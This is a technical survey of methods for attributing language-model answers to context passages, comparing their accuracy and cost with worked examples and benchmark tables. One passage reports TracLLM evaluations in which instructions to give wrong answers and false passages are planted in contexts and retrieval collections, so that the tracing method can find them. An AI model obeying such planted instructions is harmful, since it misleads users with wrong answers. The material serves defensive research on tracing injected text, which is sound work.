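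*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived the Shapley weighting and used it in Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of subsets. The weighting gives far more weight to contexts that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 32 sentences, an ablation that keeps only one has about 150 million times the weight of one that keeps 16. The weight is infinite for the full and empty contexts, which forces the fit to be exact there. In the *Harbour Light* example, this moves all the error to the contexts with a single passage, where the fit gives a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.10.

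Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with a standard implementation of Kernel SHAP by top-k drop. ContextCite consistently identified more influential sources, and its advantage was clearest with few ablations. This supports equal weights when only a few dozen runs are practical. The test compared estimates from a limited number of ablations, so it does not show that exact Shapley values would do worse.

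### How well ContextCite predicts removals

In the main evaluation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), to generate responses for up to 1,000 random examples from each of TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail. They scored the sources for each sentence of a response with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, then averaged the top-k drop and LDS over the sentences.

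They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and with three methods that remove nothing:

- *Average attention* adds up the attention that the claim's tokens pay to each source, averaged over all heads and layers.
- *Gradient norm* measures how sensitive the claim's log-probability is to small changes in the embeddings of a source's tokens.
- *Semantic similarity* uses a separate model to compare the meaning of the source with that of the claim, so its scores do not depend on how the language model behaved.

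With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed all four methods, and more ablations could improve it further. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it may work well on one model but not on another. ContextCite also led in tests with Mistral-7B and with MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches. It led again in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, which used 32 ablations on HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail.

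For k = 1, ContextCite can at best equal leave-one-out, which finds the largest single drop by definition. LDS favors ContextCite because it tests the scores on random ablations, the kind of data ContextCite fits its weights to, whereas leave-one-out never removes more than one source at a time. The drops for k = 3 and k = 5 are a fairer test, since they remove a few sources from an otherwise complete context, a case neither method is designed around. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out on those drops too.

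### What each method costs

Nearly all of the cost lies in running the language model, since fitting the regression takes little time. The number of runs depends on the length of the context:

| Context | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley values | ContextCite, 32 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 retrieved passages | 6 | 64 | 32 |
| Average CNN/DailyMail article, 32 sentences | 32 | 4.3 billion | 32 |
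| Average TyDi QA article, 166 sentences | 166 | about 10⁵⁰ | 32 |
| Longest TyDi QA article, 872 sentences | 872 | more than 10²⁶² | 32 |

On an average news article, ContextCite needs about as many runs as leave-one-out, although each run reads only about half of the article. On the average TyDi QA article, it needs about a fifth as many. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) notes that a fixed number of runs saves computation only when the context has more sentences than that number. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 256 ablations when they applied the scores to pruning contexts and verifying answers, and leave-one-out takes less computation than that for most of the articles in these datasets. Leave-one-out can also be made more efficient, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* studies how few runs are enough to approximate all of its scores at once.

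Scoring a handful of passages rarely needs estimates, because the model can be run on every subset. The three *Harbour Light* passages have eight subsets, so eight runs give the leave-one-out scores, the exact Shapley values and the complete table of combinations. The table shows whether two passages have an effect only when both are present.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. That is probably too high, because generating a response takes one step per token, while scoring an existing response takes a single pass over all of its tokens, and the ablated contexts are shorter than the original. The runs are independent, so a system with enough hardware can do them all at once. It can also wait to run them until a reader asks where a statement came from.

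As with leave-one-out and Shapley values, the same runs work for every claim in the answer. A three-sentence summary therefore needs 32 runs in total rather than 96, plus a separate regression for each sentence.

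## Cheaper scores: fewer model runs, attention and gradients

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for every source, and even ContextCite takes dozens of runs for each answer. With a 70-billion-parameter model, that can take far more computation than generating the answer. Some methods reduce the computation by still removing sources but running the model fewer times, on shorter texts, or with fewer parameters. Others use quantities from inside the model, such as attention weights and gradients, without removing any sources.

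### Caching, coarse-to-fine search and a smaller model

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to approximate leave-one-out scores by combining three shortcuts.

The first avoids repeated work. Each token in a language model takes in information only from the tokens before it, so deleting the 30th sentence of a context doesn't change how the model processes the first 29. Software can keep the intermediate results for those sentences from the original run (the *keys* and *values* that later tokens attend to) and recompute only what follows the deletion. In theory, this halves the computation on average across all sentences. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only through small rounding errors.

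The second is to remove whole paragraphs one at a time, keep the few with the highest scores, and then remove single sentences one at a time from the shortened context. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of four sentences each, and the search keeps two paragraphs. The search needs ten runs on nearly the full context and eight on a context about a fifth as long. Leaving out each of the forty sentences in turn would take 3.75 times as much computation.

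This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences individually. For Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The search is most likely to go wrong when two paragraphs state the same fact, because removing either one changes little and the search may discard both.

The third shortcut is to use a smaller stand-in model from the same family, which is given the large model's answer and computes how much less likely that answer becomes without each source. The smaller model doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Stand-ins from a different family, such as Mistral-7B for Llama, did somewhat worse.

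These scores still describe the small model. If the large model learned a fact in training and the small one did not, the small one will depend more on the passage that contains it. It is safer to use the small model as a filter and rescore the remaining sources with the large one. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the sentences with outlying scores for the 70-billion-parameter model.

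Because these reductions multiply, caching, the paragraph search above and a model with 1/70 of the parameters would together cut the computation about 500-fold in theory. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 300 times, which made scoring the sources 30 times faster than generating the answer.

The AttriBoT paper tested how well each method's ranking recovered the sources with outlying leave-one-out scores on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. However, the test suits AttriBoT, which, unlike ContextCite, is designed to approximate leave-one-out scores.

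Liu and colleagues also compared the rankings with the sentences that crowd workers had marked in HotpotQA. They used mean average precision, which equals 1 when all the marked sentences come first. Speeding up exact leave-one-out 300-fold lowered this score by only 10%.

### Guided search in long contexts

TracLLM takes the coarse-to-fine idea further, for contexts of tens of thousands of words. The user chooses K, the number of sources to find, and the search has four steps:

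1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups of sources.
2. Score each group.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is a single source.

For 200 passages and K = 5, the first round scores eight groups of 25, and up to five more rounds score at most ten groups each. If the scores are Shapley values estimated from 20 shuffles, this takes at most about 1,160 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring the passages directly. The later runs are also much shorter, because the discarded groups are no longer in the context.

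*TracLLM* also changes the scores by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's effects across the shuffles, rather than all of them. In the *Harbour Light* example where the model needs both P1 and P2, this raises P1's score from 2.20 to 4.39, the same as its leave-one-out score, because the average now includes only shuffles in which P1 comes after P2. A passage that works only in combination therefore gets full credit, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect of the context.

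A source's final score is the maximum of this modified Shapley value, twice its leave-one-out score, and the probability of the answer when the context contains only that source.

The main tests used planted passages, so the cause of each answer was known. In one set, the researchers inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into a long document. In another, they added five false passages to the collection from which a retriever drew 50 passages. Each method had to name five passages. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MuSiQue is a multi-hop dataset like HotpotQA. Precision is the share of the named passages that contained planted text.

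| Method | Planted instructions, MuSiQue: precision | Seconds per answer | Planted falsehoods, HotpotQA: precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 shuffles | 0.68 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| Shapley values, 20 shuffles | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.78 | 282 |
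| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |

TracLLM matched Shapley values estimated from 20 shuffles in about a fifth of the time on MuSiQue and half the time on HotpotQA. The difference in time grows with the length of the context. In one example with 40,000 words of context, computing the Shapley values took 18 times as long as running TracLLM. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one of five copies of an instruction leaves the other four in the context.

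Testing each source alone, the fastest method in the table, was as precise as TracLLM on MuSiQue and took a hundredth of the time. It works there because each planted passage can produce the wrong answer on its own. In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favorite phrase and another told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase, so the model needed both. Testing each source alone found 14% of these texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

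That test ran on GPT-4o-mini without using its probabilities. TracLLM instead compared the new answers with the original using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, so the search can work with text alone. These results show less clearly how well it would do on ordinary evidence, because an instruction to give a particular answer probably has a stronger and more distinct effect than a sentence in a news article.

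### Comparing whole output distributions

A leave-one-out score uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. ARC-JSD, the method in *Attributing Response to Context*, uses the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. For each position in the answer, let P be the distribution with the full context and Q the distribution without one sentence. The method compares them by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

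JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/M(t)) over all tokens t. JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. A sentence's score is the JSD summed over the answer's tokens.

Suppose the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90 and "Iceland" 0.10 with all three passages, but 0.05 and 0.95 without P2. The JSD is 0.62 bits, and it would be the same if the two distributions were swapped, so that removing P2 made "Norway" far more likely. The score measures how much a passage changed the output, but not whether it made the claim more or less likely. A distractor that almost led the model to a different answer can therefore rank above the passage that produced the answer.

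ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence, as leave-one-out does. The paper reports that it was up to three times faster than the alternatives, which included ContextCite with 256 ablations. An average MuSiQue context has 94 sentences, so ContextCite needs 2.7 times as many runs as ARC-JSD. But each ContextCite run includes only about half of the context, so the difference in computation should be smaller.

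The tests used Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Accuracy was how often the highest-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marks as evidence, and ARC-JSD's accuracy was about 10.7% higher than the baselines' on average. The baselines did not include ordinary leave-one-out, so some or all of the gain may come from removing one sentence at a time rather than from comparing whole distributions. The labels also mark sentences that support the answer (corroborative), which may not be the ones that caused the model to give it (contributive).

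One MuSiQue example asks for the birth date of a member of the band Ratata. Qwen2-7B answered with Mauro Scocco's birth date. The sentence that gives the date scored 18.64, and the sentence that names him as the band's singer scored 0.11. It would be easy to conclude that the model ignored the link between the singer and the band. But another sentence in the context also connects Scocco with Ratata, so the model could still make the link after losing either one. (The printed scores can't be in bits, since a four-word answer in another example scores 41.86, far more than one bit per token.)

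The paper also suggests that if no sentence reaches 0.02 bits, the system could report that the model used no passage, instead of naming the highest-scoring one. This is a sensible default, although every score can also be low when the same evidence appears more than once.

### Estimating every removal from derivatives

All of these methods need more model runs as the context grows, unless they use a smaller search or a fixed number of ablations with no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) proves that, under one assumption, the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the context.

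The method treats removal as gradual. Let wᵢ be the degree to which source i is masked, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), and let φ(w) be the log-probability of the claim at those settings. The leave-one-out test needs the value of φ when wᵢ = 1 and every other w is 0. A Taylor series expresses this value through derivatives of φ at the full context:

φ(only source i masked) = φ(full context) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + higher-order terms

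Here aᵢ is the first derivative with respect to wᵢ, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for all sources. The second-order term bᵢᵢ is harder to compute, because n sources have n² terms bᵢⱼ, and computing all of them would be wasteful when only the n terms bᵢᵢ are needed.

To solve this, the algorithm draws an independent random number gⱼ with mean 0 and variance 1 for each source. One evaluation of the model's derivatives in the direction these numbers define gives the sum Σⱼ bᵢⱼgⱼ for every source i at once. Multiplying the sum by gᵢ produces bᵢᵢgᵢ² plus terms that contain gᵢgⱼ for two different sources. Over many random draws, the first term averages to bᵢᵢ and the others average to zero. The same technique works for the higher orders with complex random numbers. The algorithm then directly removes the few sources whose estimates are least certain.

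The assumption, called *stability*, is that for every positive number B, the terms of order r have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α does not depend on the length of the context. At first order, this limits the sum of the sources' squared effects, so only a limited number of sources can have large effects, however long the context is. At higher orders, the terms shrink quickly enough that the method can ignore all but the first few orders.

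If the stability assumption holds, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations. This expression is about 15 for ε = 0.1, 215 for ε = 0.01 and 2,600 for ε = 0.001, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. If there are fewer sources than that, removing each one in turn takes fewer evaluations. The algorithm therefore saves evaluations mainly for very long contexts, or for scores for single tokens.

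The paper also proves a matching lower bound. No algorithm that uses only φ's values, gradients and directional derivatives can guarantee the same accuracy for every stable function with fewer evaluations, up to a constant factor. The proof uses quadratic functions, for which the leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of a matrix. The bound describes the worst case, so a method designed for contexts where only two or three sources matter might still need fewer evaluations.

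An evaluation in this theorem takes more compute than an ordinary run, because it goes forward and backward through the model while tracking derivatives of several orders. It also requires the model's weights and a way to mask a source gradually. The method multiplies the source's share of attention by 1 − wᵢ in every head and layer, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The resulting scores estimate the effect of masking a source, which can differ from the effect of deleting its text.

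The experiment tested one model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on one prompt with 12 short passages, of which only the seventh contained the answer. The researchers removed that passage directly and estimated the effects of the other eleven, which were irrelevant to the question. The terms shrank over the first four orders, as expected under the stability assumption, but four orders on one prompt cannot establish that assumption for language models in general. The researchers call the experiments minimal and note that removing passages directly may be faster when there are only 12.

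### Average attention and gradient norms

A model computes attention weights whenever it writes an answer, so using them as scores takes almost no extra computation. In the ContextCite experiments, average attention performed almost as well as ablation on Llama-3-8B but much worse than ablation on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it also did poorly on the later Phi-3.5-mini. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between larger models, with mean average precision about 10 points higher on Qwen2.5-72B than on Llama-3.1-70B.

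The likely reason is that attention heads serve different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, which Phi-3.5-mini answered by listing distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to exactly those numbers in the context, while two others, in layers 6 and 25, attended to words that seemed unrelated to the reply. An average gives all three heads the same weight. It can hide the useful heads if many others attend to unrelated words, or if those others concentrate their attention on a few irrelevant tokens.

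Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence within a single head. A head can attend to a token without the token's information changing the output, and high attention to a pronoun may reflect information carried over from an earlier name.

Gradient norms measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a source's tokens. Computing them requires a backward pass, which uses more time and memory than an ordinary run. The standard baseline adds up the sizes of the gradients for all the tokens in a source. In the tests with planted passages, *TracLLM* reports precision between 0.05 and 0.33 for this method, the lowest of all the methods on five of the six datasets. The paper suggests that gradients may become noisy in long contexts.

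The effect of a small change to a source can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.999, and removing a source would lower its log-odds by 10. The probability would fall to about 0.04, a drop of 3.1 in log-probability. But at 0.999, the log-probability changes by only 0.001 per unit of log-odds, so extrapolating from the gradient predicts a drop of 0.01. In a claim with several tokens, the ones the model is confident about therefore contribute very little to the gradient, even if they depend entirely on one source.

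### Learning which attention heads to use

If some heads reflect influence and others do not, a method can learn how much to rely on each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call theirs AT2, for Attribution with Attention. It scores a source s as

score of s = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that the claim's tokens pay to the source in head h of layer l, summed over the tokens of the source and averaged over those of the claim. The coefficient θₗₕ is the learned weight of that head. Average attention is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

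The coefficients come from ablations run on training examples rather than on the answer being traced. The researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each, masking about half of the context's tokens each time. AT2 predicts the effect of each ablation by adding the scores of the remaining tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the actual log-odds of the claim.

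AT2's scores have no fixed scale, because a correlation does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. They show which sources matter more, but a score of 2 does not mean that removing the source lowers the log-odds by 2. AT2 adds up the predicted effects of the sources, so, like ContextCite, it has difficulty with passages that have an effect only in combination.

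Training takes 64,000 runs of the model, so it starts to save runs after about 2,000 answers compared with ContextCite at 32 runs per answer, or after 250 compared with 256 ablations per answer. Ablations are therefore better for tracing a single answer, but a service that attributes every answer it gives would soon save runs by training. Each model needs its own coefficients.

After that, scoring a new answer on Llama-3.1-8B takes less than half the time of one forward run and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass. This holds even if the software must recompute the attention weights, which many fast implementations of attention don't store. Thirty-two ablations take at least thirty times as long as this scoring, even if each processes only half of the context.

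Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples each from CNN/DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They measured the top-5 drop and LDS. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's method with many ablations, and it consistently beat average attention and gradients. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, which suggests that the model's attention weights contained the information needed for attribution but averaging obscured it.

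AT2 did about as well when trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, as when trained on examples of the task itself. The training used single tokens as sources, but the coefficients also worked for sentences. Removing the passages with low AT2 scores improved the answers on HotpotQA.

### Attributing an answer to the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This complicates attribution, because the answer may depend on the context only through the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that Anna Berg was born in Norway and then answers "Norway". If we delete P2 but keep the reasoning fixed, the model can still copy the country from the reasoning, so P2 appears to have had no influence.

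Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also used AT2 to attribute final answers to sentences or tokens in both the intermediate reasoning and the context. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on DROP and on survey questions about global issues. AT2 again performed about as well as using many ablations to fit a separate surrogate model for each answer, and better than gradients and average attention.

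These scores show which reasoning sentences the answer depended on. To find the passage that caused one of those sentences, the user has to treat the sentence as a claim and attribute it too. For *Harbour Light*, the first attribution would lead from "Norway" to the sentence about Berg's birthplace, and the second from that sentence to P2.

### Tracing context-dependent tokens with gradients

Most tokens in an answer, such as "the" or the second half of a name, don't need a passage to explain them. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which first finds the tokens that depend on the context and then applies gradients only to those.

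In the first step, the model processes the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each token, MIRAGE computes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions and selects the token if the divergence reaches a threshold. By default, the threshold is the answer's mean divergence plus one standard deviation. Because this threshold is relative to each answer, MIRAGE can select tokens even in an answer that hardly depended on the documents. Users can instead calibrate a fixed threshold on a sample of human-labelled answers.

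In the second step, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have written in place of each selected token without the documents, such as "Sweden" instead of "Norway". It then computes the gradient of P("Norway") − P("Sweden") with respect to the embedding of each token in the documents. The subtraction reduces the influence of words that make any country more likely, such as "born", and emphasizes those that favor Norway in particular. MIRAGE keeps the tokens with the top three or top 5% of gradients and cites the documents that contain them.

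The method needs two forward runs plus one backward pass for each selected token, regardless of the number of documents. Long answers with many context-dependent tokens therefore take the most computation, and backward passes take a lot of computation in large models.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements for 1,144 pairs of an answer and a document, with questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The answers came from a small multilingual model fine-tuned to answer from retrieved documents. With the top 5% of tokens, MIRAGE agreed with the human labels in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after calibration on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters agreed in 84.2% of cases with machine translations into English, and in 68.0% without them.

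The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so these figures do not show how often MIRAGE found the cause. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a retrieved document explained that a resident who sets off an alarm by accident can stop the siren by entering a code on the keypad. The model wrote that entering the code can *prevent* false alarms. MIRAGE cited no document for this sentence, and Qi and colleagues count that as correct because the document does not support it. But the sentence looks like a misreading of that document. If it is, MIRAGE missed the passage that an editor would need to find the error. Removing the document and measuring the sentence's probability would settle whether the document caused it, but their evaluation did not include removal tests.

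In *Attributing Response to Context*, MIRAGE was less accurate than ARC-JSD at finding the marked sentence. But MIRAGE was designed to cite whole documents, and the researchers had to add up its token scores to rank sentences.

### Access, cost and accuracy

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A run is one forward pass of the model over the context and answer.

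| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | Tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | Weights, for caching; with a stand-in, only the large model's answer and the small model's weights | Down to less than 1/300 of exact leave-one-out | Stand-in scores correlate with those of Llama-3.1-70B at 0.94 (8B) and 0.88 (1B) |
| TracLLM | Probability of the original answer, or text alone | About 1.5 to 11 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B | Precision of 0.78 to 0.98 for five planted passages |
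| ARC-JSD | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One run per sentence | Top sentence matches human labels about 10.7% more often than the baselines, on average |
| Sketching | Weights, higher-order derivatives and gradual masking | On the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε derivative evaluations | Proved under stability; one prompt with 12 passages on Llama-3.2-1B |
| Average attention | Attention weights | Less than one run | Close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, poor on Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini |
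| Gradient norm | Weights | One backward pass | Precision of 0.05 to 0.33 for planted passages |
| AT2 | Attention weights, plus 64,000 training runs for each model | Less than half a run | Similar to ContextCite with many ablations, on top-5 drop and LDS |
| MIRAGE | Weights | Two runs, plus a backward pass for each selected token | 83.4% agreement with human labels of support, 86.7% with calibration |

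## Evidence spread over several sentences or stated twice

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite each give every source a single score. These scores are easy to interpret when each source affects the claim independently. When the claim depends on two passages together, or when two passages state the same fact, the three methods can give the same passage very different scores.

### What the supporting labels record

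HotpotQA's labels mark individual sentences. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that one to three sentences were enough for every example in their HotpotQA test.

Each MuSiQue question is built from two to four simpler ones, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. The dataset marks the whole paragraph that answers each simpler question. The *Harbour Light* question would be split into "Who directed *Harbour Light*?", supported by P1, and "In which country was Anna Berg born?", supported by P2.

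Both kinds of label mark the sentences a person needs. The model may have used fewer of them, or used an unmarked sentence that states the same fact. If a method gives a marked sentence a low score, either the method missed a source or the model did not depend on that sentence. Comparing scores with labels can't show which happened, but deleting the sentence and measuring the change in the claim's probability can.

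High agreement with the labels is also weak evidence that a method finds causes. A program could pick out the labeled sentences by comparing the question's wording with each passage, without running the language model, even if the model had answered from memory.

### Answering a two-step question from one passage

A model can sometimes answer a two-step question without taking the first step, even if the question was written to need two passages. The context may contain only one plausible answer. In the *Harbour Light* example, the model can pick the only country that the context connects with a birth. A model that learned the director's name in training also doesn't need P1.

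Suppose that P2 alone already makes "Norway" likely:

| Passages kept | Probability of "Norway" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| P2 only | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| P1 only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Removing P1 lowers the log-odds by 0.81, while removing P2 lowers them by 4.39. P2 has an even larger share of the Shapley values, at 3.99 against 0.41 for P1, and an unpenalised linear fit gives the same two numbers. Both methods give P1, the linking passage, so little credit that it would not count as a source under the factor-of-two rule that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for relevance.

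A reader who sees only P2 cannot check the answer, because P2 doesn't mention the film. A tool that shows sources so readers can check answers therefore has to look for supporting passages as well as influential ones.

P1's low score also doesn't prove that the model ignored it. A model might use the director's name when the context supplies it and fall back on the only available birthplace when it doesn't. Such a model could produce exactly the probabilities in the table, so no removal test would distinguish it from a model that always ignores P1. Replacing P1 with a passage that names Carla Stein as the director could distinguish them, because P2 would no longer answer the question. If the model still answers "Norway", it is taking the shortcut, and if it stops, it was using P1.

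### Two passages that state the same fact

Now return to the model that needs the link, and add a fourth passage that repeats P2:

- P4: Norway is Anna Berg's country of birth.

"Norway" has a probability of 0.90 when P1 is present with P2, P4 or both, and 0.10 otherwise. The log-odds are therefore 2.20 or −2.20, a gap of 4.39. P3 still has no effect.

Removing P1 lowers the log-odds by 4.39, which is its leave-one-out score. P2 and P4 both supply the birthplace, so removing either one alone leaves the log-odds unchanged, and each scores 0.

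For the Shapley values, add the three passages in each of the six possible orders and see which one brings the whole rise of 4.39:

| Order | Passage that raises the log-odds |
|---|---|
| P1, P2, P4 | P2 |
| P1, P4, P2 | P4 |
| P2, P1, P4 | P1 |
| P2, P4, P1 | P1 |
| P4, P1, P2 | P1 |
| P4, P2, P1 | P1 |

Adding P1 produces the rise in four of the six orders, so its value is 4/6 of 4.39, or 2.93. Each copy produces it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6 of 4.39, or 0.73.

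An unpenalised linear fit to all eight combinations gives each passage a weight equal to its average effect over the four combinations of the other two. P1 has an effect in three of the four, whenever P2 or P4 is present, so its weight is 3/4 of 4.39, or 3.30. P2 has an effect only when P1 is present and P4 is missing, so its weight is 1/4 of 4.39, or 1.10, and P4 gets the same weight.

Each of these results answers a different question:

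| Measure | P1 | P2 | P4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4.39 | 0 | 0 | Does the answer become less likely if only this passage is missing? |
| Shapley value | 2.93 | 0.73 | 0.73 | What is this passage's share of the context's total effect? |
| Linear fit | 3.30 | 1.10 | 1.10 | How much does this passage add on average, if each of the others is as likely to be missing as present? |
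| Removing P2 and P4 together | – | 4.39 for the pair | 4.39 for the pair | Does the answer depend on the context giving the birthplace somewhere? |

An editor who wants to correct the birthplace needs the last row, because correcting only P2 would leave the copy in P4. The linear fit gets that row wrong: its weights imply that removing both copies lowers the log-odds by 2.20, which is half the true effect. They also imply that removing one copy lowers the log-odds by 1.10, when the true effect is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail this way when many sources contain the same information, because the response changes only once all of those sources are removed.

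The problem grows with the number of copies. If m passages state the birthplace, each has a Shapley value of 4.39/(m(m+1)) and a linear weight of 4.39/2ᵐ. With five copies, these are 0.15 and 0.14. Adding up the copies' scores does not fix this, because the five Shapley values total only 0.73, compared with 2.20 when P2 is the only copy. The difference goes to P1, whose value rises to 3.66. A better method is to group the copies before scoring and remove them as a single source. The group then scores 4.39 by leave-one-out and 2.20 by the other two methods, as P2 did on its own.

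*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing both copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. Masking one copy, the other or both gives the same pattern of results whichever copy the model used. The model may not have relied on a single copy, since it can take in information from both at once.

### Scores under controlled duplication

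In February 2026, Sengupta and colleagues tested scoring methods on GPT-2 by adding redundant text to prompts containing SQuAD questions. They duplicated or paraphrased parts of the prompt, or inserted overlapping passages. They compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same, and counted any change in the scores as instability of the method.

That rule is too strict for leave-one-out. Adding P4 to the *Harbour Light* context leaves the answer's probability at 0.90 but changes the effect of deleting P2. The drop in P2's score from 4.39 to 0 reflects a real change in how the answer depends on the passages.

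Their own method, RISE, scores a part of the prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output. This measures how much that part reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest of the context. In the paper's example, two people tell a walker to turn left to reach a café, a third says to turn right, and the walker turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to get the credit and the second, who only repeats the advice, to get almost none.

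The definition does not do this. The paper proves that two exact duplicates both score zero, because neither adds information to the other. RISE therefore treats copies the same way leave-one-out does. The paper also states that adding redundant text never changes the scores of the original parts, which cannot be true if the added text duplicates one of them.

The measurements do not show a clear advantage for RISE either. On 20 SQuAD examples, the researchers measured how far each method split credit between copies, where lower is better. Attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and removal 0.73. An appendix reports 0.07 for RISE under duplication, without explaining the difference. In another test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results, with a split of 0.01 against 0.84 for attention. For both methods, removing the two highest-scoring parts lowered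 the answer's log-probability by 3.79 more than removing the two lowest-scoring parts. For attention, removing the highest-scoring parts lowered it by 3.15 less.

This is fair evidence that attention spreads credit over overlapping text, though only for GPT-2. But a low split does not show that a method found the repeated fact, because the split is also low when both copies score zero.

### Repeated facts in long documents

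Yuan and colleagues published a larger study in October 2026, using documents in which repetition occurred naturally. One report says that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. This figure appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The dataset marks only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

They examined 420 questions from two datasets: MMLongBench-Doc, which contains long PDF files, and MMDocRAG, which supplies 15 retrieved texts and images per question. For each fact that an answer needs, they had a language model, Claude, list every place in the document or the retrieved material that establishes it. Two people independently checked 60 of the questions.

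In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of the questions had an unmarked copy of a needed fact. In MMDocRAG, 28% had an unmarked text or image that supplied such a fact by itself. The reviewers found copies that the annotation had missed. Correcting for these raises the estimates to about 30–33% and 34–36%, respectively, but the correction relies on only 15 questions per dataset. Copies were most common in financial reports, where over half of the questions had one, compared with 4% for tutorial slides.

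These copies make evaluations that accept only the marked location unreliable. On the 46 questions with a copy on another page, counting the copies as correct raised the share of first-ranked pages that contained the evidence by 13 to 24 percentage points, depending on the retriever. DocAttriBench is a benchmark built by masking one region at a time to choose the evidence and filtering out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with them, so it under-represents the questions that are hardest for one-at-a-time removal.

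The main experiment repeats the P4 calculation on real documents. Yuan and colleagues gave each model six pages, including the marked page and a page with a copy, and took the questions it answered correctly. They then covered either the marked evidence or every known copy with gray boxes. (The text-only model saw a placeholder instead.)

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked evidence covered | Still correct with every known copy covered | Correct in the first case but not the second |
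|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column shows how often a test that covers one location would miss the answer's dependence on the fact. Covering random lines of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers. For comparison, when a fact seemed to appear only once, 11% to 33% of correct answers stayed correct after that place was covered.

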